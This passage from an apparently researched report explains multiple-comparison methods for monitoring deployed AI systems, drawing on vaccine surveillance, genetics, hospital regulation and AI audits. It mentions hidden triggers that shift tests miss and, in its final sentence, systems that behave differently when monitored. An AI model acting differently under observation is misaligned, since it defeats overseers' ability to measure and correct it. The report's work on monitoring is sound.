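| Unspecified adverse effects | 1–3 | seen after other vaccines with the same method |
| Influenza | 35–56 | winter season |
| Cough | 44–55 | winter season |
| COVID-19 | 52–56 | winter season |

The scan therefore found no new safety problem, and the few alarms were easy to review. Correcting for the number of outcomes could not prevent the seasonal alarms, because the increase in cases was real. It came from respiratory infections spreading towards the end of the follow-up period, not from the vaccine.

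The earlier booster study shows that a search this wide can miss a strong cluster of cases. Among 2.5 million people who received Pfizer-BioNTech's booster, eight of the 20 cases of acute myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, fell on days 3 and 4. If the cases had been spread evenly, 0.7 would be expected on those days. For those two days alone, the probability of eight or more is about 1 in 4.4 million, or slightly beyond 5 sigma. Correcting for the whole scan multiplied this probability by about 70,000, the implied trial factor, and the resulting p-value of 0.0163 missed the threshold of 0.01.

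Myocarditis was already a known rare side effect of these vaccines, so the cluster was probably real. The American programme that ran the scan also ran weekly tests of 23 outcomes chosen in advance, which do not need a correction of this size. Yih and colleagues describe the scan as a complement to those tests.

Most alerts from such screens do not lead to a new finding. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* reports that three recent studies by the US Food and Drug Administration produced no alert that reviewers classed as a new signal. In a pilot study of British primary care records, reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals and closed more than 400 at the first check. Li and colleagues found significant results in 33 of the 44 tree-based studies they reviewed, but a significant result at this stage is only a candidate for a proper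 causal study.

The tree can be built from things other than diagnoses. *High‐Throughput Screening Using the Self‐Controlled Tree‐Based Scan Statistic to Identify Medications* scans a tree of drugs for links to one outcome, severe liver injury, and *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* scans family trees of viral and bacterial genomes in New York City. The monitoring body could arrange its deployments in a tree by developer, model and version, and use the scan to find the level at which a shift occurred.

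### How genetics changed its standard

The candidate-gene studies that Pawitan and Sjölander describe failed because they had neither a strict threshold nor a routine second stage. Researchers chose a gene that seemed biologically plausible, tested it in a few hundred people, and published if the p-value was below 0.05. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed 166 reported associations that researchers had tested at least three times, and found that only six had replicated consistently.

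As with the monitoring body's comparisons, a 5% rule produces mostly false findings when real effects are rare. Researchers expected real effects to be common enough among the genes they chose for biological plausibility, but evidently they were not.

Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas derived the modern threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in 1996. They assumed that humans have 100,000 genes with five variants each, and that both versions of every variant would be tested, which gave a million tests. The true number of genes is closer to 20,000, but the threshold remained in use because later surveys of human variation, which measured how strongly neighbouring variants are correlated, also estimated around a million effectively independent common variants in people of European descent.

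Geneticists combined the threshold with replication. *Genome-Wide Association of Body Fat Distribution in African Ancestry Populations*, a typical example, retested promising variants in different groups of people and counted a variant as replicated only if its effect had the same direction as before. For new findings across the genome, it also required a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the combined data.

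The strict threshold forced research groups to pool their participants, since no single hospital could recruit enough people to pass it.

### How English hospital regulation used screening

England's hospital regulator ran two screens that resemble the monitoring body's task, one to detect unexpectedly high death rates and the other to choose which trusts to inspect.

The mortality screen could in principle follow about 200,000 series, one for each of 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 trusts. For each series it kept a running score, called a CUSUM, which rises when deaths are well above expectation and otherwise falls, but never below zero. This floor prevents a long period of low mortality from masking a later deterioration.

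Spiegelhalter and colleagues first set the threshold by limiting the FDR to 10%. This made the threshold change with the data, which was hard to justify to a general audience. It usually came out near a p-value of 0.001, so the regulator fixed it there. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. This was fewer than chance alone would produce across 200,000 separate series, partly because the regulator merged many small groups of patients.

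After an alert, the regulator checked the data and, if it still had concerns, wrote to the trust asking for an explanation. It was cautious because a pilot scheme for monitoring death rates among doctors' patients, run after the family doctor Harold Shipman murdered more than 200 patients, had also flagged blameless doctors who looked after elderly people in care homes. The regulator pursued 42 of the 85 hospital alerts in the year to July 2008 with the trust involved. Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that most alerts did not reappear afterwards, but some would have faded anyway because of the winner's curse.

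A parallel system at Imperial College London has a longer record. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts between 2007 and 2016, about 90 a year. The system monitored 122 diagnoses and procedures in roughly 154 trusts, with a separate data series for each diagnosis or procedure at each trust. Each series had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months. If the system's assumptions about noise were right, chance should account for about 19 alerts a year, or one in five.

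Cecil and colleagues then examined what happened to 204 alerts. The regulator pursued 154, and in 106 of those (69%) the trust's own investigation found care that could be improved. In 38 cases, the trust thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Half of the investigations found problems with how staff recorded diagnoses. These case-note reviews are a better second stage than another month of death rates, because new statistics would repeat a recording error. But nobody reviewed similar notes at trusts without alerts. A careful reviewer might find something to improve in most wards, so the 69% does not show how well the alerts identified bad care.

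The inspection screen did have a comparison group. Trusts declared whether they met a set of national standards, and the regulator checked these declarations against more than 1,700 items of data. It inspected the 10% of trusts that looked most doubtful and a random sample of the rest. In 2006, inspectors overturned 26% of the declarations they checked in the most doubtful group and 13% in the random sample.

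The screen thus doubled the inspectors' success rate, but if those rates held for all trusts, the selected tenth would contain only about 18% of the false declarations. Without the random inspections, the regulator would have known only the 26% rate among the selected trusts.

Intelligent Monitoring, a later tool that combined about 150 indicators into one risk score for each trust, did worse. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 inspections. Inspectors found poor performance in 39 of the 50 cases rated high risk and in 43 of the 53 rated low risk. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the regulator could not use the tool to decide where to inspect first. A single score may suit this purpose badly because a serious failure in one department barely changes an average over 150 indicators.

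The monitoring body would learn much less from random checks than the hospital regulator did, because real shifts are much rarer than false declarations. After a 3-sigma screen, 16 missed shifts remain among nearly 100,000 unflagged comparisons, and a random sample of 200 would include one about every two and a half years. The body could measure its misses with less effort by adding a known number of errors to some of its stored answers and counting how many the screen flags.

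## Scanning AI systems and their effects: what has been tried

Few organisations watch AI systems as closely as England's regulator watched its hospitals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9% had a plan for surveillance after deployment. However, researchers have built tests that detect changes in AI systems, and economists have searched employment records for effects of AI. Most of these studies make tens or hundreds of comparisons, far fewer than the monitoring body's 100,000.

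### A plan for medical AI

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests with stated error rates. They say current checks are often manual, sporadic and based on average performance, which can hide a decline in one group of patients.

The first test in the plan compares data from before and after deployment to check whether the mix of patients has changed, a disease has become more common, or the same symptoms now point to a different diagnosis. If it finds a significant change, a second test checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance. A further step looks for the patients most affected. This order saves effort because a change in the mix of patients can be detected from patient records alone, while measuring accuracy requires confirmed diagnoses, which may arrive late or never.

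Requiring two tests in a row also reduces power. If each catches 80% of the changes that matter and they are independent, together they catch 64%. The plan also assumes that the model stays fixed while its patients change, which is a bigger problem for the monitoring body. If an operator replaces the model while the patients stay the same, there is no change for the first test to detect, so the second never runs. The body should therefore test performance after every replacement, whatever the input data look like.

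Dolin and colleagues recommend SAFFRON and e-BH for running many monitors at once. Neither would help much with the monitoring body's monthly list. Real shifts there are too rare for SAFFRON, and e-BH finds fewer than half as many of them as Benjamini-Hochberg does. Their plan also leaves out language models, because they consider monitoring unsolved even for simpler systems that only make predictions.

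### Which model is answering?

A company that reaches a language model through another firm's servers can't see which version it is getting. The provider may compress the model to save money, or change it without notice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for such changes. The user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers position by position. If the same model produced both sets, answers should match about as well between the sets as within them. Shuffling answers between the sets shows how large a difference chance would produce.

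Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models that they had compressed or watermarked themselves. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. They then audited 31 commercial endpoints from the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one provider's version of one of four Llama models, which Meta publishes, so a trusted copy was available. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. One of Perplexity's versions differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

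Gao and colleagues tested some endpoints with three sets of prompts and applied a Bonferroni correction across the sets, aiming for a 1% error rate per endpoint. They mention no correction for testing 31 endpoints. This hardly matters, because they repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the ten tests failed. If each test fails by chance 1% of the time, at least half will fail in no more than 2% of audits, however strongly the tests are correlated. Among 31 endpoints, that means at most 0.6 false flags on average, and far fewer if the samples are independent. Among 1,000 endpoints, the same bound would allow an average of 20.

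A flag means only that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's, and they may be no worse. On a set of coding problems, the measured distance between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so the monitoring body could screen endpoints with the test and then measure accuracy on those it flags. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

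*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to shadow APIs, third-party services that claim to provide official models. It covers three providers, eight model configurations and four benchmarks, with each test at the 5% level. If every configuration went through all four benchmarks, chance alone would produce 1.6 rejections on average. But one provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 each differed from the official models on two benchmarks, which would happen by chance once in 400 tries for a given model if the tests were independent. A separate fingerprinting method also pointed to a mismatch.

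### Watching one behaviour over time

A regulator that has certified a model may want to check it repeatedly for changes in one behaviour, such as how often it produces toxic text. Richter, He and colleagues built an e-process for this purpose in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024). The certified model and the current one answer the same prompts, and another program scores each answer between 0 and 1. A small neural network learns from past scores how to bet that the two models differ. The test raises an alarm when the bets have grown the starting stake to 20 times its size, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

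To measure the test's power, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models and saved ten altered versions of each. Even for the versions closest to the original, the test detected almost 80% of changes within 2,000 prompts. Larger changes often took only a few hundred prompts to detect.

The regulator can also set a tolerance, so that small changes raise no alarm. Richter and colleagues illustrated this by training a Llama model on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and all five versions became more toxic. The most toxic version had learned to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An auditor who checked only the changes that sounded dangerous would have missed that version.

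The false-alarm guarantee comes from a proof, and the experiments are too small to check it closely. With one of the five versions, the test raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two tolerance settings, where 1.2 would be expected at a 5% rate. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms. The probability of at least three is 11.6%. Atkinson found the same mistake in Hawkins's Stonehenge calculation. Richter and colleagues also tried several versions and many tolerance settings, so it is not surprising that one of the combinations gave a result like this.

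The 5% guarantee covers repeated looks at one behaviour in one model. A Bonferroni correction for 100,000 comparisons would require about five times as many prompts, a few thousand instead of hundreds, because the stake grows roughly exponentially as prompts are added. Richter and colleagues explain how to test several behaviours together when any change counts, but leave open how to set a tolerance for several at once. They also warn that the test is not designed to detect a change confined to rare inputs, such as a hidden trigger, and that nobody has a reliable way to score some important behaviours, including deception.

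### Many groups, one model

A model that performs well on average may still perform badly for some groups. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) treat the search for such groups as a multiple testing problem. Their main example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They used data on 6,781 people to look for groups with an unusually high false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who were labelled high-risk.

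Cherian and Candès formed the groups by combining race, sex and age. The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. For each group, they tested the null hypothesis that its false positive rate exceeded the average by no more than 5 percentage points, and they applied Benjamini-Hochberg at a false discovery rate of 10%. The groups overlap heavily, but they prove that with yes-or-no outcomes this overlap produces the kind of positive dependence under which the procedure remains valid in large samples. The procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25, whereas earlier analyses had concentrated on race.

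On another measure, how often a high-risk label proves correct, the audit flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. The procedure counts these as three discoveries, but because the groups overlap, a problem confined to white women under 25 could have produced all three.

An auditor may also want to certify that a group is treated acceptably. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing any false certificates. Their method needs a lot of data to certify most of the groups that deserve it. In one simulation that limited the chance to 10%, it certified 15% of those groups with 100 data points and 71% with 1,600.

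According to *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026), most audits that allow for uncertainty report it but don't specify when to fix the model, keep watching, collect more data or do nothing. The English hospital regulator did have a procedure for deciding how to respond to its alerts.

| Study | Comparisons | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints, with one or three prompt sets each | Bonferroni across prompt sets, none stated across endpoints |
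| *Real Money, Fake Models* | eight model configurations, four benchmarks | 5% level for each test |
| Richter and colleagues | one behaviour of one model at a time | repeated looks |
| Cherian and Candès | about 50 overlapping groups, one model | Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% |

### The employment gap for young workers

The best-known search for effects of AI on society concerns jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divides them into five equal groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations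 is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

This result comes from a fairly wide search. The study covers six age groups, more than 600 occupations and nine measures of exposure: the main one, three based on how people use the Claude model, and five alternatives from other researchers. The age groups and measures alone allow 54 comparisons between the most and least exposed jobs. The two main regression tables contain 288 coefficients, with asterisks based on a separate significance test for each.

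The number of comparisons can't explain a gap this large. In the main regression, employment growth for the youngest workers was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The standard error is 3.6 points, so the gap is about 5 sigma. It would take roughly 75,000 independent comparisons to have a 5% chance of finding a deviation that large in either direction by chance. Of the 24 coefficients in the version without controls, four pass a 5% test. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would keep two, both for workers aged 22 to 25. The five alternative measures of exposure give similar results.

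In the study, employment of young workers fell most where people use AI to automate tasks, a 5.4-sigma result. Some of the other findings are weaker. Workers aged 41 to 49 did better where people use AI to assist them, but only at 2.4 sigma. Newer data on AI use raise this to about 3.0 sigma, although both estimates rely on the same employment records. Neither estimate would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 36 coefficients in the table, which requires 3.2 sigma.

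### What the controls change

The more serious doubt is whether AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the estimate changes a great deal when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for one of these differences. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for 22- to 25-year-olds. The two samples of firms overlap.

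| Adjusted for | Gap, firms followed since 2018 | Sigma | Gap, firms followed since 2021 | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 5.0 | −19.3 | 5.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.3 | −17.4 | 4.6 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 3.3 | −18.5 | 3.9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 1.7 | −5.9 | 0.8 |
| All three | −8.0 | 1.4 | −5.1 | 0.7 |

Adjusting for education shrinks the gap by at least half, and what remains could easily be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this adjustment may remove part of the effect of AI, which is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Alternatively, something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The two explanations are hard to separate with these data because graduates make up at most 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. More payroll records of the same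 kind would shrink the standard errors but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Older workers in the same occupations serve as a partial negative control. A general slump in these occupations should have affected them too, so their steady employment is evidence against a slump. This comparison can't rule out a cause that affects only people starting their careers.

The relative position of the most exposed young workers rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then returned to roughly its old level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Something other than generative AI can therefore move this measure by 13 points, which makes the recent fall of 18 points much less remarkable than 5 sigma suggests. But the pandemic was exceptional, and one episode is not enough to estimate how widely the measure normally varies, as Efron's or Spiegelhalter's methods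 would require. The recent fall has also lasted more than three years, while the pandemic swing reversed in about two.

### New data and other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published the pattern in August 2025, so the data since then come closer to a confirmation. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Only this growth counts as new evidence, because the rest of the gap comes from the years that suggested the pattern. This growth amounts to a further fall of about 5% relative to less exposed jobs in 11 months.

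Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also changed their headline measure. Earlier versions led with estimates of 13% and then 16%, which adjusted for events at each firm, whereas the 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates. Switching measures can create a forking path, but they disclose the change and recalculate the old figure on the new basis. They add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They now plan to update the results every month, so anyone using them to trigger an alarm would need a method that allows for repeated looks.

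Other data show a smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 is 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1. The ADP figure for the same period is 13.2 points, too far outside that interval for sampling noise to explain the disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. However, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022.

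The main rival explanation is remote work, which may make firms reluctant to hire people who need training. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who dates the decline in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT. It also describes a New York Fed analysis that linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler reached a similar conclusion from online professional profiles and job postings. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The difference may come from the data or from how each study defines a junior worker.

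Employ America notes that recent graduates were already losing ground before generative AI, and that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. Both objections make AI a less likely cause of young people's general difficulties in the job market. They are less relevant to the gap between occupations, which can widen even if total employment barely changes. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

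For a monitoring body, passing a correction for multiple comparisons is easier than establishing how large an effect is. The gap in this episode passes comfortably, but its size depends on which dataset economists use and whether they adjust for education.

### Thousands of deployments, few models

One difficulty specific to monitoring AI systems is that thousands of deployments may run on the same few models and fail in the same way, whereas hospitals have different doctors.

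Even separate models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

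These percentages show which wrong answers models choose, not whether their error rates rise in the same months. The monitoring body would have to estimate the correlation between deployments' monthly error rates from its own records. If 50 deployments of one model had a correlation of 0.05, their average would be as precise as that of about 14 independent deployments. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number would be two. Finding the same problem in a second deployment of the same model is therefore weak confirmation.

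The body could handle this by splitting each deviation into the average across all deployments of that model and the remainder. A change in the average suggests that the model itself is the cause, and pooling the deployments makes that change easier to detect. A large remainder suggests a problem in a single deployment. If the noise in different deployments has a correlation of 0.5, subtracting the average removes enough of it to raise an isolated shift from 4 standard errors to 5.6. With a correlation of 0.05, the shift stays at about 4.1. This calculation assumes that all 50 deployments share the noise equally, which may not be true if some answer medical questions and others recommend films.

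Benjamini-Hochberg should still work when deployments are positively correlated, except that an occasional month could produce thousands of false alarms. e-BH works under any correlation. None of the studies of AI systems described here tests either procedure across many deployments of one model. The COMPAS audit comes closest, but its correlation came from overlapping groups of people.

Shared mistakes also matter if the body uses one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. A judge that misses half of all errors would make a rise in the true error rate from 2% to 2.56% look like a rise from 1% to 1.28%, shrinking a 4-sigma shift to 2.8 sigma. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each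 pair of model and judge against answers known to be right or wrong. The body could use its stored answers for this if people had checked them.

### Baselines that expire

The customer-service deployment's 2% baseline is based on a year of data. If the operator replaces the model, those data describe a system that is no longer in use. Gao and colleagues point out that providers can also update a model without telling anyone. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that statistical methods for fairness audits, including Cherian and Candès's, were developed for fixed models.

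A new baseline is less precise because it uses fewer months of data. The table shows how this affects a shift of 4 standard errors when reviewers grade 10,000 answers a month. The last column uses the 3.83 sigma threshold from Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% in the running example.

| Months of data in the baseline | Shift in standard errors | Found by the 3-sigma rule | Found at 3.83 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
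| Baseline known exactly | 4.0 | 84% | 57% |
| 12 | 3.8 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 68% | 36% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 43% | 16% |

If the body ignores this uncertainty, it will also get repeated false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 2% but the first month's measured rate is 1.86%, one standard error too low. Every later month will then look about 1 sigma too high, and a 3-sigma rule will be about 17 times as likely to raise a false alarm as it should be.

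Replacing a model also interrupts methods that build up evidence slowly. If operators replaced their models every six months, an e-process that takes seven months to detect a rise from 2% to 2.3% would usually have to restart before detecting it.

The tests by Gao, Richter and their colleagues don't need a long history, because they send the same prompts to the old and new models. The body could do this at every replacement, and it could keep the old model's answers to prompts it had already used in case the provider withdrew that model. The comparison would almost always find some difference, since the operator has deliberately installed a different model. The body would therefore need a tolerance like those in the tests by Dolin, Richter and Cherian, so that an alarm means the behaviour has changed by more than an acceptable amount.

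Stored prompts gradually become less like what customers ask, so the body would have to keep adding new ones. The comparison also can't show what happens when a new model meets its real users. Learning that still takes months of ordinary monitoring. All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, so their error rates would not hold for a system that reacted to being monitored.
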